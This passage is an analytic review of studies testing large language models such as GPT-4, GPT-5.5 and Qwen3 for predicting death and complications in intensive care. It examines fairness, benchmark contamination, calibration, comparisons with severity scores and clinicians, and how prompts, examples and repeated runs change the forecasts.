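Zhu and colleagues also compared forecasts across age, sex and race, checking whether each model classed members of different groups as high-risk equally often and caught the same share of true cases in each group. Zero-shot LLMs generally came closer to equal treatment than the trained models. Some conventional models trained on the full data amplified differences by age and sex, and fine-tuning language models sometimes made disparities worse. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned models picked up accidental links between demographic details and outcomes.

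The finding is plausible, since a model trained on one hospital's past records will learn that hospital's practices, including unfair ones. But the MIMIC test sets contained only 17 or 20 deaths. If ten of the patients who died were women and ten were men, failing to predict one more woman's death would lower the sensitivity for women by ten percentage points.

Brown and colleagues found GPT-4 the fairest of their models, but noted that this fairness came with poor performance. Random guessing would be fairer still, since it flags men and women, old and young, at the same rate and misses the same share of cases in each group, so fairness alone does not show that a model is useful. Equal flagging is also the wrong goal for some forecasts, because older ICU patients die more often. For clinical use, it matters more that a stated risk of 30 percent means the same for a patient of 80 as for one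 of 40, which requires checking calibration within each group.

### Whether the models had seen the records before

Contamination differs from leakage in that it comes from the model's training text, not the prompt. If that text included the benchmark's records, the model may reproduce memorized patient outcomes instead of predicting them, and any accuracy gained this way will disappear on patients from other hospitals. GatorTron and two other BERT-style models were trained on MIMIC-III notes, but Zhu and colleagues could not find out which patients those notes covered and so could not exclude them. OpenAI and most other developers do not publish their training texts.

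MIMIC is available only to researchers who apply for it and accept its terms, so complete records should be rare on the open web. Even without memorizing patient records, a model trained on the many papers about MIMIC may have learned which measurements best predicted death in that one Boston hospital. Much of this knowledge is sound medicine and would apply elsewhere, but some of it helps only on the benchmark. The COVID-19 data from Tongji Hospital are more exposed because anyone can download them from the code-sharing site GitHub. The 2020 paper that introduced them also proposed a simple rule for predicting death in those patients.

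Evidence from other medical benchmarks suggests that contamination is a real risk. *LiveClin* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of questions about clinical cases, reports that GPT-5 and other models did markedly better on older cases, which their training text could have included, than on recent ones. Contamination may explain the gap, but so may changes in medicine since the models were trained. Neither explanation applies directly to predicting death, which depends less on new treatments than on signs that doctors have known for decades.

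The readmission results of Wang and colleagues are some evidence against wholesale memorisation, because a model that had memorised the outcomes of patients in MIMIC-III would not rank their readmissions at chance or below. But those prompts contained medians and yes-or-no codes that the researchers had computed themselves, so they would not have resembled any document in the training data. The first-day forecasts used the clinicians' own sentences, which a model could match to memorised text far more easily if they had been in its training data.

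Zhu and colleagues address the problem by comparing when the data and the models were released. This comparison can rule out that a model was trained on the records only if they appeared after its training data ended. MIMIC-III has been available since 2016, years before the release of any LLM in these comparisons that can answer a question about a patient. The AUROC of 0.908 is the best evidence so far that an LLM can predict death from the first day's notes, but the only convincing way to check it is to repeat the test on records that have never left a hospital.

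## Hospital cohorts compared with severity scores and doctors

A hospital that tests an LLM on its own patients avoids the main weakness of MIMIC, because no developer is likely to have trained a model on those records. It can also compare the LLM with whatever its doctors already use. Researchers have done this for cardiac arrest, pneumonia, stroke and bleeding in the brain, mostly at a single hospital and with at most a few hundred patients. The LLM usually ranks patients by risk about as well as a score or a doctor. How useful that makes it depends on how well the score or doctor did and on whether the LLM's percentages were roughly accurate. Several of the studies did not check the percentages.

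### Cardiac arrest and the early GPT-4 tests

The most solid early test comes from Basel. *Prediction of outcomes after cardiac arrest by a generative artificial intelligence model* (Amacher, Arpagaus and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 713 adults admitted to the university hospital's ICU after a cardiac arrest between 2012 and 2022, 309 of whom died in hospital. The prompt listed sixteen facts from the arrest and the admission, such as age, minutes before resuscitation began, first heart rhythm, lactate level and whether the pupils reacted to light. GPT-4 had to give a yes or no and a percentage for each of two outcomes, survival and leaving hospital with no more than moderate brain damage. The researchers ran each case three times, in new chats, and averaged the percentages.

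GPT-4 predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.81, 0.83 and 0.84 for three scores designed for cardiac arrest. With 309 deaths, the Hanley and McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.015 for GPT-4's AUROC. This makes the result one of the few in the field precise enough to show that the model and the scores performed about equally.

A tie was also the most likely result, because the researchers chose the sixteen facts that the scores use, so GPT-4 had no information that the scores lacked. It had learned from general medical text roughly the same weights that the scores' developers derived from patient data. That is remarkable for a model from 2023, but it offers little to a hospital that can already calculate the scores for free. An LLM's obvious advantage is that it can read the notes, but Amacher and colleagues did not test this because sending patients'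 charts to a cloud service would have raised privacy problems.

In 8 to 14 percent of cases, depending on the run, GPT-4 also gave contradictory estimates, such as a higher chance of surviving with good brain function than of surviving at all. It corrected all of them when the researchers sent a standard request to reconsider. The corrections barely changed the AUROC for death, but they raised the AUROC for neurological outcome from 0.75 to 0.84. Without them, GPT-4 would have done clearly worse than the severity scores, which reached 0.82 to 0.84. Software could detect such contradictions automatically, but it would miss forecasts that are consistent and wrong.

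Other groups tested GPT-4 on ICU patients at about the same time. *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a review of 41 papers, includes two such studies from 2024. Oh and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict deaths from sepsis in data from the Korean Sepsis Alliance, and Liu and colleagues tested the same two models on predicting which patients receiving high-flow oxygen through the nose would later need a breathing tube. Chung and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on surgical patients. Stamm and colleagues point out that its forecasts of the length of ICU stay were off by 1.1 days on average, the same average error as a dummy model that used no patient information. LLMs also forecast length of stay badly in the public databases.

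### Scores that are easy to beat

An LLM can beat a severity score because the LLM predicts well or because the score predicts poorly for those patients. *Developing a high-performance AI model for spontaneous intracerebral hemorrhage mortality prediction* reported an AUROC of 0.83 for APACHE II in ICU patients with bleeding in the brain. The score's AUROC was 0.69 in the very ill sepsis patients mentioned earlier and 0.62 in a Chinese study of severe pneumonia. An LLM with an AUROC of 0.78 would do worse than APACHE II in the first group but much better in the last.

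In *Comparing the performance of radiomics, nomograms, machine learning, and large language models*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen3 to estimate the risk of death for 599 pneumonia patients from hospitals in Shanghai and Xiamen, about 183 of whom died within 28 days. ChatGPT did best of the five, with an AUROC of 0.78, and Claude and Gemini reached 0.75. All three did better than five severity scores, including SOFA and APACHE II, which reached 0.62 to 0.70. XGBoost, trained on these hospitals' patients and on features that software extracted from their lung scans, reached 0.90.

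The severity scores were probably at a disadvantage. In the paper's patient summary, the middle half of patients have an oxygenation index (a measure of how well the lungs take up oxygen) between 266.0 and 266.1 and a breathing rate of exactly 18. People with severe pneumonia vary far more than that, so these are most likely standard values filled in for missing measurements. Pneumonia scores give points for fast breathing and low blood pressure, and SOFA gives points for poor oxygenation, so none of them can separate patients whose values are all the same. The LLMs received the same uniform values, but they also had dozens of other items, including markers of inflammation.

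It is not even certain that the 0.78 belongs to ChatGPT. Lin and colleagues took the risk that each LLM wrote and fed it into a neural network, which they had trained on 479 of the patients. The network makes its own forecast from the patient's data and blends the two:

final risk = G × (risk from the trained network) + (1 − G) × (risk from the LLM)

G is a weight between 0 and 1 that the network sets separately for each patient. The paper attributes the 0.78 to ChatGPT, but does so while describing the blended system, and it gives no separate AUROC for the blend. The figure seems to be ChatGPT's own, because a model that used only the lung-scan features reached 0.87, and a blend that included those features should not fall to 0.78.

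Once their labels are corrected, the counts of right and wrong answers suggest that ChatGPT performed worse than its AUROC of 0.78 implies. According to the paper's key, 78 of the 120 test patients died and 42 survived. A random fifth of this cohort would contain about 37 deaths, so 42 deaths is plausible, 78 is nearly impossible, and the labels are almost certainly swapped. With the labels corrected, ChatGPT identified 18 of the 42 patients who died (43 percent sensitivity) and 58 of the 78 who survived (74 percent specificity). At that specificity, a method with an AUROC of 0.78 would typically identify about two thirds of the deaths. The AUROC and the counts may therefore come from different outputs, one blended and one not. ChatGPT was right about 76 patients, while predicting survival for everyone would have been right about 78.

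XGBoost's reported sensitivity and specificity fit a test set with 29 deaths, not 42, so the 0.90 and the 0.78 were also not measured on the same patients. The gap is wide enough that XGBoost with lung scans probably predicted better. Beyond that, the study is weak evidence for or against LLMs in pneumonia.

### What "comparable to the score" can hide

Small samples are the most common problem in these studies. *Large-Language-Model Mortality Risk Stratification in the Intensive Care Unit* (2025) compared four LLMs (GPT-4, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek's R1) with APACHE II on 70 patients from one centre. The researchers asked each LLM to rate each patient's risk of dying in hospital as high, intermediate or low, without telling it to use APACHE II. The LLMs rated more patients as high-risk than APACHE II did, and fewer of those patients died than APACHE II predicted. When the researchers added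 discharge summaries from earlier hospital stays, only Gemini identified a low-risk group.

Estimates from only 70 patients are imprecise. If 20 of them had died, an AUROC of 0.80 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.67 to 0.93, which covers both poor scores and excellent trained models. Death rates within risk groups are also uncertain. If 20 of 40 high-risk patients died, the true rate could be anywhere from 35 to 65 percent. APACHE II is also a questionable reference for calibration, since older scores often predict too many deaths in today's units, as SAPS 3 did in Mexico. Some of the gap between predicted and actual deaths may therefore be APACHE II's error. The finding that the LLMs put too many people in the top risk group is more believable, because several models did this and GPT-4o did much the same with the Boston patients with kidney failure.

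Categorical answers such as "high risk" have no fixed percentage attached, so nobody can check their calibration directly. Yes-or-no answers have the same problem. *Beyond traditional prognostics* (2025) asked ChatGPT-4.0 and AtlasGPT, which looks up neurosurgical literature before it answers, four yes-or-no questions about each of 82 patients with bleeding around the brain. The researchers asked each question three times and averaged the answers. The answers varied in only 3.2 percent of cases, and three identical answers average to 0 or 100 percent, neither of which a doctor could give to a family as a risk.

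A Japanese study that did measure calibration shows most clearly how much an AUROC can leave out. *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (Matsumoto, Ishihara and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 on 175 patients who came to a Kumamoto emergency department with bleeding inside the brain, not all of whom went on to intensive care. The models received the admission data and a few images from the brain scan, and estimated the probability that the patient would be dead or at least moderately disabled at discharge. GPT-5 reached an AUROC of 0.85 and GPT-4.1 0.84. A model that the group had trained on 352 earlier patients at the same hospital also reached 0.85.

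The three were equal by that measure. The researchers then compared each model with a baseline that gives every patient the average risk. The trained model clearly beat this baseline, with a Brier score 23 percent lower. The GPT models did worse than the trained model, and their results on a second measure of overall fit (Nagelkerke R²) were low or below zero, where a value below zero means the forecasts fit the outcomes worse than the average risk would have. The GPT models had ranked the patients well but given them the wrong risk percentages. When Matsumoto and colleagues calculated the net benefit of acting on the forecasts, the GPT models helped only at high thresholds.

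If the group had reported only the AUROC, as many papers do, it could have reported that an untrained LLM matched a trained model. When an LLM performs comparably to a severity score in a small, single-centre cohort and calibration is not reported, the result shows that the LLM has learned the main signs of a bad prognosis and can rank patients reasonably well. The result does not justify giving a family the LLM's percentage or using it to set a threshold, and it provides little evidence of how well the LLM would rank patients at another hospital.

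In *GPT-4 as a Clinical Decision Support Tool in Ischemic Stroke Management* (2025), GPT-4 predicted death within 90 days of a stroke caused by a blocked artery with an AUROC of 0.89 (confidence interval 0.81 to 0.98), compared with 0.70 and 0.77 for two published machine-learning models. Chance could explain its lead over the better of the two (p = 0.07). Both models were ready-made, and one trained on the hospital's own stroke patients would have been harder to beat.

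### LLMs against doctors

Few studies have compared LLMs' and doctors' forecasts of the same outcome for the same patients. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful comparison so far. It studied ICU patients in Antalya, Turkey, who had bled around the brain from a burst aneurysm. In the two weeks after such a bleed, parts of the brain can lose their blood supply, a complication called delayed cerebral ischaemia. GPT-5.5 Thinking, used in May 2026, and two specialists with 14 and 16 years in intensive care predicted who would develop it. All three worked from the same data, first from day 1 only, then with day 3 added, then with day 5. A separate panel, which did not see the forecasts, decided who had had the complication. Of the 201 patients with a clear answer, 60 had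 had it.

| AUROC | Day 1 | Days 1, 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.703 | 0.747 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking, answers grouped into four bands | 0.666 | 0.724 |
| First specialist (four bands) | 0.724 | 0.764 |

The second specialist did about as well as the first. Before the comparison, Ay and colleagues had decided to count the LLM as non-inferior if the confidence interval for its AUROC minus each doctor's stayed above −0.10. The LLM met this criterion at all three stages. The margin is generous, because with enough patients an LLM could pass with an AUROC of 0.65 against a doctor's 0.72, which most people would not consider equal.

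The day-1 result also depends on how the doctors answered. To spare them fatigue, the researchers let them choose one of four bands (0 to 25 percent, 26 to 50 and so on), while the LLM gave an exact percentage. Patients in the same band are tied, so coarse answers usually lower a forecaster's AUROC. When Ay and colleagues grouped the LLM's answers into the same bands, its day-1 AUROC fell to 0.666. This was 0.058 lower than the first specialist's (confidence interval for the difference −0.109 to −0.012), so the LLM failed the test and the specialist was probably better.

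The apparent gain from adding four more days of laboratory values and observations also nearly disappeared on reanalysis. By day 5, 16 of the 60 patients already showed signs of the complication, so some of the "forecasts" described something that had started. The panel used the records to date each case, and the researchers repeated the analysis without those 16 patients. The LLM's AUROC was then 0.706 with day 1 alone and 0.710 with all three days. Few studies of this kind check for leakage so thoroughly.

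GPT-5.5 was less likely than the doctors to make the dangerous mistake of classing patients who developed the complication as low-risk. It did this for 2 to 7 of the 60 such patients, depending on the stage, compared with 7 to 9 for one specialist and 10 to 14 for the other. It made fewer of these mistakes because it called fewer patients low-risk overall. Among patients who never developed the complication, it classed 31 percent as low-risk, while the specialists classed about 53 percent that way. A doctor could get the same effect by lowering the threshold for concern, but this would lead to the same extra scans and monitoring. The LLM's stated confidence was only a weak guide to which forecasts were good, averaging about 74 out of 100 when it was right and 73 when it was wrong. Forecasts with a confidence of 75 or more were wrong less often than the rest, but about a quarter of them were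 still wrong.

Doctors do not normally forecast from a data sheet, so the comparison probably underestimates them. On day 1 the two specialists reached 0.724 and 0.712, while SEBES, a simple score for brain swelling on the first scan, reached 0.716. Clinicians seem to do better at the bedside. MDedge's *Physicians, nurses beat clinical scores for ICH outcome prediction* describes a five-centre study in which the doctor and nurse treating each patient with a brain haemorrhage gave a forecast within 24 hours of admission. Doctors and nurses both predicted disability at three months better than the usual scores did. They had examined the patient, and no LLM in these studies has had a comparable source of information.

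For brain haemorrhage, an LLM that matches a severity score may therefore still do worse than the staff on the ward. In 2026, a letter by Wang and a reply by Mintz, Erekat and colleagues in the *Journal of the Neurological Sciences* discussed how LLMs are prompted to make forecasts for these patients and which clinicians they are compared with. The two issues are connected, because Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* that the wording of a prompt can change an LLM's decisions about the same patients. How a doctor compares with an LLM can therefore depend on the prompt.

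### Whether LLMs overestimate risk in every disease

Several of these studies found that LLMs predicted too many bad outcomes, but the evidence is mixed on whether this is a general trait.

| Study | Patients and model | Outcome | Error in the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Large-Language-Model Mortality Risk Stratification in the Intensive Care Unit* | General ICU, four LLMs | Death in hospital | Too many classed as high-risk |
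| *GPT-4 as a Clinical Decision Support Tool in Ischemic Stroke Management* | Blocked-artery stroke, GPT-4 | Death within 90 days | Probably much too high |
| Lin and colleagues | Pneumonia, five LLMs | Death within 28 days | Probably too high in four of the five |
| Ay and colleagues | Burst aneurysm, GPT-5.5 | Delayed cerebral ischaemia | Slightly too high by day 5 |
| Amacher and colleagues | Cardiac arrest, GPT-4 | Death in hospital | None on average (44% predicted, 43% died) |
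| Amacher and colleagues | Cardiac arrest, GPT-4 | Death or severe brain damage | Too high (61% predicted, 54% observed) |
| Matsumoto and colleagues | Brain haemorrhage, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 | Death or disability at discharge | Too low |

The errors differ in size as well as direction. In the stroke study, GPT-4 gave an average risk of 55.1 percent to the patients who died and 31.5 percent to those who survived. Its overall average would match the actual death rate only if 41 percent of the patients died, and far fewer people usually die within three months of this kind of stroke, so it probably overestimated the risk. In Antalya the error was mild, and by day 5 a stated risk of 40 percent corresponded to an actual risk of about 32 percent. In the pneumonia study, with the labels corrected, Qwen3 wrongly predicted death for 66 of the 78 survivors and Claude for 45. ChatGPT did so for only 20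 but missed more than half of the deaths.

LLMs have no information on how often an outcome occurs at a given hospital. If they keep most of their forecasts in a middle range, they will overestimate rare outcomes and underestimate common ones, which would explain most of the table. Death within 90 days of a stroke is fairly rare, and the models overestimated it. Some disability at discharge is common after a brain haemorrhage, and the GPT models underestimated it. In Basel, 43 percent of patients died, which is close to the middle, and GPT-4's average forecast was almost exact. The second Basel row does not fit this explanation, because 54 percent of patients had a poor neurological outcome and GPT-4 still overestimated it.

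In the Basel study, the direction of GPT-4's error also depended on the question. Its yes-or-no answers were too optimistic about survival, predicting that 484 patients would survive when 404 did. For the same patients, it predicted that 506 would die or suffer severe brain damage when 387 did, and 166 of those 506 left hospital with a good outcome. The second error is more worrying in practice because most ICU deaths after cardiac arrest follow a decision to withdraw treatment from a patient whom doctors expect to recover poorly.

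A hospital therefore cannot correct an LLM by lowering all its forecasts by a standard amount, which would have made the forecasts in Kumamoto worse.

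## Controlled experiments on prompts, examples and repeated runs

The percentages an LLM gives depend on how it is prompted as well as on the patient's illness. Most of the hospital studies used a single prompt, so they could not show how much a different prompt would have changed the forecasts. In a controlled experiment, researchers keep the patients and the model the same and change one part of the input, such as the instruction, the example cases or a single blood pressure reading. Sometimes they repeat the identical request. The ranking of patients by risk usually changes slightly, but the percentages and the number of patients above a threshold can change a lot.

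### Four prompts for the same 435 patients

*Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, by Kuo and colleagues, reports the clearest test in intensive care. In March 2026 the team used ChatGPT (GPT-5.3 Instant) to estimate the risk of death in hospital for 435 ICU patients with bleeding in the brain, 86 of whom died. The model received 18 facts from admission, including the patient's level of consciousness, the pupils' reaction to light and whether the patient needed drugs to maintain blood pressure. A zero-shot prompt asked only for a probability between 0 and 1. A few-shot prompt added example patients with known outcomes. A chain-of-thought prompt told the model to write out intermediate steps before answering, and another prompt combined those steps with the examples. For comparison, the team trained an XGBoost model on the same 18 facts from 1,016 other patients at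 the same three hospitals.

The counts below follow from the sensitivity and specificity that the researchers reported at a threshold of 0.5.

| | AUROC | Deaths caught (of 86) | False alarms (of 349 survivors) | Balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.874 | 83 | about 154 | 0.86 |
| Few-shot | 0.861 | 85 | about 216 | 0.86 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.868 | 77 | about 123 | 0.88 |
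| Few-shot with chain-of-thought | 0.864 | 77 | about 115 | 0.74 |
| XGBoost | 0.913 | 50 | about 17 | 0.16 |

The four prompts ranked patients almost equally well; their AUROCs differed by at most 0.013. XGBoost did better than all of them (p < 0.001 in each comparison), but it had the advantage of being trained on data from the same hospitals as the test patients.

The alarms varied far more than the AUROCs. With the few-shot prompt, ChatGPT flagged 301 of the 435 patients as having at least a 50 percent risk of death. That was two more patients who died and about 62 more who survived than with the zero-shot prompt. Of the patients flagged with the few-shot prompt, 28 percent died, compared with 40 percent for the prompt that combined examples and steps. XGBoost flagged 67 patients, of whom 75 percent died, but it missed 36 deaths.

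A threshold of 0.5 suits neither method, so the researchers also looked for a better one for each. The thresholds in the last column are the points where sensitivity and specificity are about equal. The researchers say they maximise the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), but for three of the four prompts the index was higher at 0.5 (for the combined prompt, 0.566 against 0.501). The thresholds in the last column still allow a fair comparison. With them, XGBoost caught 71 deaths with about 60 false alarms, and ChatGPT caught 64 or 65 with 84 to 88 false alarms, whichever prompt it had. Most of the difference between the prompts therefore came from how high ChatGPT's percentages were.

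Kuo and colleagues did no calibration analysis, and they warn against treating the thresholds as direct evidence of poor calibration. Their counts still provide some information about calibration. With the zero-shot prompt, about 149 patients received a risk of 86 percent or more, and 65 of them (44 percent) died. Across all patients, the average stated risk must have been at least 39 percent, about twice the actual death rate of 20 percent. The request may partly explain this gap, because the researchers describe the number they asked for as a "relative" likelihood of death.

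GPT-5's forecasts for the same disease in Kumamoto were too low, but the outcome there included disability and was much more common. Both results therefore fit the tendency to overestimate rare outcomes and underestimate common ones.

The researchers also had ChatGPT rank the 18 facts by importance and compared its ranking with each fact's weight in XGBoost. The two agreed only loosely, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.47. ChatGPT put the patient's best movement response near the top, while it was among the least important facts in XGBoost. This difference is not necessarily a mistake by ChatGPT. Patients who do not open their eyes often do not move on request either, so a model that already uses eye opening gains little from the movement score, even though both signs matter medically.

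The way the researchers ran ChatGPT limits what their comparison of prompts can show. They used the public web interface, which does not reveal the exact version of the model, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. They also submitted all 435 patients in one table for each prompt. ChatGPT may have applied one rough formula to every row instead of assessing each patient individually, and a patient's risk may have depended on the other patients in the table. A doctor asking about one patient would work under different conditions. Each prompt ran only once, so some of the difference between prompts may be variation between runs.

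All of the example patients in the few-shot prompt had died. Kuo and colleagues chose them to show what high-risk cases look like while keeping the prompt short, and they acknowledge that this may have pushed the model towards predicting death. Their design cannot separate the effect of including examples from the effect of including only patients who died.

### How examples change the forecast

A much larger experiment separated these effects, although its patients had cancer and were leaving hospital alive. It built on the idea that an LLM could compare a new patient with similar past patients, as doctors do, if software found the most similar ones and put their notes and outcomes in the prompt. Anil and colleagues had tested such a method on brain tumour patients, and the AUROC of a Llama 3 model rose from 0.742 to 0.813. But their prompts with and without examples also differed in wording,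 and they did not test examples from randomly chosen patients.

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) added the missing comparisons in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*. They used 14,164 records from MIMIC-IV, covering 11 types of cancer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, predicted from each discharge summary whether the patient would die within 90 days. The risk score was the probability the model gave to the answer word for death. They kept 5,666 records for the final test, and 16 percent of those patients died.

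| | Average AUROC | Predicted to die | Correct at the threshold used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, no examples | 0.828 | 69% | 46.9% |
| Fuller wording, no examples | 0.858 | 36% | 75.1% |
| Fuller wording, five random patients | 0.809 | 18% | 82.7% |
| Fuller wording, five similar patients | 0.818 | 18% | 82.8% |
| Fuller wording, no examples, fitted threshold | 0.858 | 9% | 86.5% |
| Survival for everyone | 0.5 | 0% | 83.6% |

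Examples from similar patients were hardly more useful than examples from random ones. When the researchers pooled the results for the 11 cancers, weighted by precision, the difference in AUROC was 0.006, with a confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.018. Compared with a prompt that had the same wording but included only the patient's own note, adding similar patients lowered AUROC by 0.034 and adding random ones lowered it by 0.043. Yet accuracy rose by more than seven percentage points, so reporting accuracy alone would have made the examples look helpful.

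Adding examples raised accuracy because the model had been predicting far too many deaths. Without examples, it predicted death for 36 percent of patients when 16 percent died, so most of its errors were false alarms. Anything that makes the model predict death less often will therefore remove more false alarms than it adds missed deaths. The examples did this because most of the patients in them had survived. The five random patients in each prompt included fewer than one death on average, and 46 percent of the prompts included none.

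Moving the threshold reduces false alarms without harming the ranking. Zhan and colleagues took the scores the model gave from the note alone and used separate patients with known outcomes to find the most accurate threshold for each cancer. Every threshold was 0.998 or higher because the model gave so many patients scores close to 1. These thresholds gave higher accuracy than either kind of example in all 11 cancers.

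Accuracy is a poor goal here, though, because predicting survival for every patient would be more accurate than prompting with either kind of example. The researchers also report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which can be used to estimate the share of deaths each approach identified. The note alone identified roughly three quarters of deaths at a threshold of 0.5. Adding similar examples reduced this to about half, and using the fitted thresholds reduced it to about a third. A hospital that wanted to offer palliative care to patients near the end of life would probably prefer the note alone, which was the least accurate of the three but identified the most deaths. Whichever approach it used, it would have to choose the threshold for that purpose.

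The examples also improved the Brier score, from 0.227 to 0.144, but the model's scores were still less useful as probabilities than the average death rates for the 11 types of cancer. Giving every patient the average rate for their type would produce a Brier score of about 0.13.

To see how the examples affected the answers, Zhan and colleagues fitted an equation for each patient's score with similar examples. They converted the scores to log-odds, a scale on which probabilities can be added and subtracted sensibly, and put all the quantities in standard units:

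score with examples = constant + 0.55 × (score from the note alone) + 0.43 × (deaths among the five examples)

The number of deaths among the examples counted for nearly as much as the patient's own note. If the model had used the examples only to understand the task, the note would have had a weight close to 1 and the number of deaths a weight close to 0. Some of this influence could be sensible, because patients who resemble those who died are at higher risk. But the number of deaths still had a weight of 0.17 when the examples were random and so carried no information about the patient.

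Even well-chosen examples made the ranking worse, because the model then relied partly on the outcomes of similar patients, which were a weaker predictor than the note. Counting the deaths among the five most similar patients, without an LLM, gave an AUROC of 0.72, while the model reached 0.858 from the note alone. It also made little difference which example patient had which outcome. The AUROC did not fall when the researchers shuffled the outcomes among the five examples, although for 48 percent of patients all five had the same outcome, so shuffling changed nothing.

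Prompt length may also have contributed, because five full notes lengthened the prompt from about 2,700 to 16,000 tokens and LLMs tend to use information in long texts less reliably. Zhan and colleagues did not test a prompt padded with irrelevant text, which would have separated the two explanations. In patients set aside for development, adding similar examples lowered the AUROC of the model's answers from 0.846 to 0.795, but a simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers still reached 0.845. The model therefore still held the information, and the examples seem to have distorted its answer more than its processing of the note.

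A stronger search tool for finding similar patients recovered about half of the performance lost by adding examples, and using short summaries instead of full notes recovered most of it. No version with examples did better than the patient's note alone. Examples may be more useful where the input is harder to interpret. For instance, they raised GPT-4o's AUROC on structured data in a test by Zhu and colleagues, though that test included few deaths.

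Both experiments suggest that a model's predictions shift toward the outcomes in the examples it is given. Kuo and colleagues showed ChatGPT only patients who had died, and the number of alarms rose from about 237 to 301. Zhan and colleagues showed Qwen mostly survivors, and predicted deaths fell by half. But when ChatGPT also had to write out its steps, the fatal examples did not raise the number of alarms (about 192 with them and 200 without). Writing out the steps may have reduced the effect of the examples, or the difference may be chance, since each prompt ran once. Zhan and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, so their experiment does not show whether it would help.

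A hospital that adds example cases to a prompt also changes how often the model predicts death. Five examples cannot match a death rate of 16 percent, because one death in five is 20 percent and none is zero. If the hospital has patients with known outcomes, it can use them to set a threshold or recalibrate the predicted percentages without changing how the model ranks patients by risk.

### What wording alone can do

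The first two rows of the table above differ only in the instruction. The original instruction to Qwen was to classify the patient's 90-day "survival outlook" as positive or negative, without an explanation of either word. The fuller version defined positive as likely to survive beyond 90 days and listed factors to consider, such as symptoms and response to treatment. Predicted deaths fell from 69 to 36 percent, and the AUROC rose by 0.025 in the pooled comparison. With the original instruction, Qwen classified only 29 percent of pancreatic cancer patients correctly.

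Much of this is probably because the original question was ambiguous. The outlook for someone with advanced cancer is negative in the everyday sense even if they are likely to live another six months. The "at risk" prompt given to GPT-4o for the Boston patients with kidney failure was similarly ambiguous. A prompt for prognosis should name the outcome and the period and say what each answer means. This takes little effort, and it improved the ranking in Zhan and colleagues' experiment, while none of the sets of examples did.

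Another obvious remedy is to state the hospital's death rate in the prompt. Patel, Timsina and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Exploring Temperature Effects on Large Language Models Across Various Clinical Tasks*, using patients whom doctors had admitted from five New York emergency departments. With randomness at its lowest setting, GPT-4 still predicted nearly twice as many deaths as occurred and GPT-3.5 more than two and a half times as many, while Llama 3 predicted fewer than half. Stating the death rate therefore did not make these older models predict the right number of deaths. It may have helped somewhat, but the researchers did not run the prompt without it.

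### Asking the same question again

An LLM can also give different answers to the same prompt. It selects each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the selection is. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always selects the most probable token. Higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be selected.

Patel and colleagues tested five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. Accuracy in predicting death stayed between 80 and 83 percent for GPT-4 and at 90 percent for Llama 3. The AUROCs of these two models were also steady, but GPT-3.5's fell from 0.68 to 0.62 at the highest temperature. The researchers concluded that clinical tasks do not require low temperatures, but their evidence is limited. The paper reports 1,283 patients and 62 deaths, yet its error rates imply that nearly 10 percent of patients died, so 1,283 is probably the number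 of notes, at two per patient. In that case, predicting survival for every patient would have matched Llama 3's 90 percent accuracy. More importantly, the researchers compared results for the whole group at each temperature and did not report how often the same patient got the same answer. Accuracy can stay constant even if the errors shift from one patient to another.

Setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove variation between runs. *Same Patient, Different Order*, a 2026 paper on clinical software agents, cites research that traces part of the remaining variation to rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how many requests the server is handling at once. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can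 change which one the model picks, and with it the rest of the answer. *Same Patient, Different Order* also notes that ranking models on a single run can put two of them in the wrong order.

A model's scores can correlate strongly between runs across a group of patients and still vary for an individual patient. Li (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash three times on the records of 111 patients with knee osteoarthritis, having it score their symptoms and forecast their condition six months later. The correlation between runs was 0.98 for one set of scores and 0.97 for another, but the three runs gave identical scores for only 31.5 percent of patients in one set and 6.3 percent in the other.

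Both figures are correct because they answer different questions. The correlation Li used, the intraclass correlation, is the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from real differences between patients:

ICC = (variance between patients) / (variance between patients + variance between runs)

When patients differ greatly from one another, the ICC stays high even if each patient's score varies between runs. Suppose an LLM's predicted risks of death for ICU patients have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between patients, and the ICC is 0.965. The standard deviation between runs for one patient is then 25 × √(0.035/0.965), or 4.8 points, and two runs would differ by 7 points or more for about three patients in ten. This variation would barely affect the AUROC, but it would matter to a patient whose predicted risk was 37 percent in the morning and 44 percent in the afternoon,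 in a unit that discusses limiting treatment when the risk is above 40 percent.

Exact agreement is a strict test for a score with many possible values, since a difference of one point would seldom change a decision. More seriously, DeepSeek predicted the symptom score less accurately in Li's comparison than simply assuming that nothing would change in six months. DeepSeek was off by 5.9 to 6.6 points on average, the assumption of no change by 5.4, and a rheumatologist who worked from the same records by 3.9. DeepSeek had agreed with the doctor's diagnosis for 95 percent of the patients, so it could describe their present condition much better than it could predict what came next. Arthritis changes slowly, which makes the assumption of no change hard to beat. In intensive care, the equivalent test would be whether the LLM adds any predictive information to the patient's current SOFA score.

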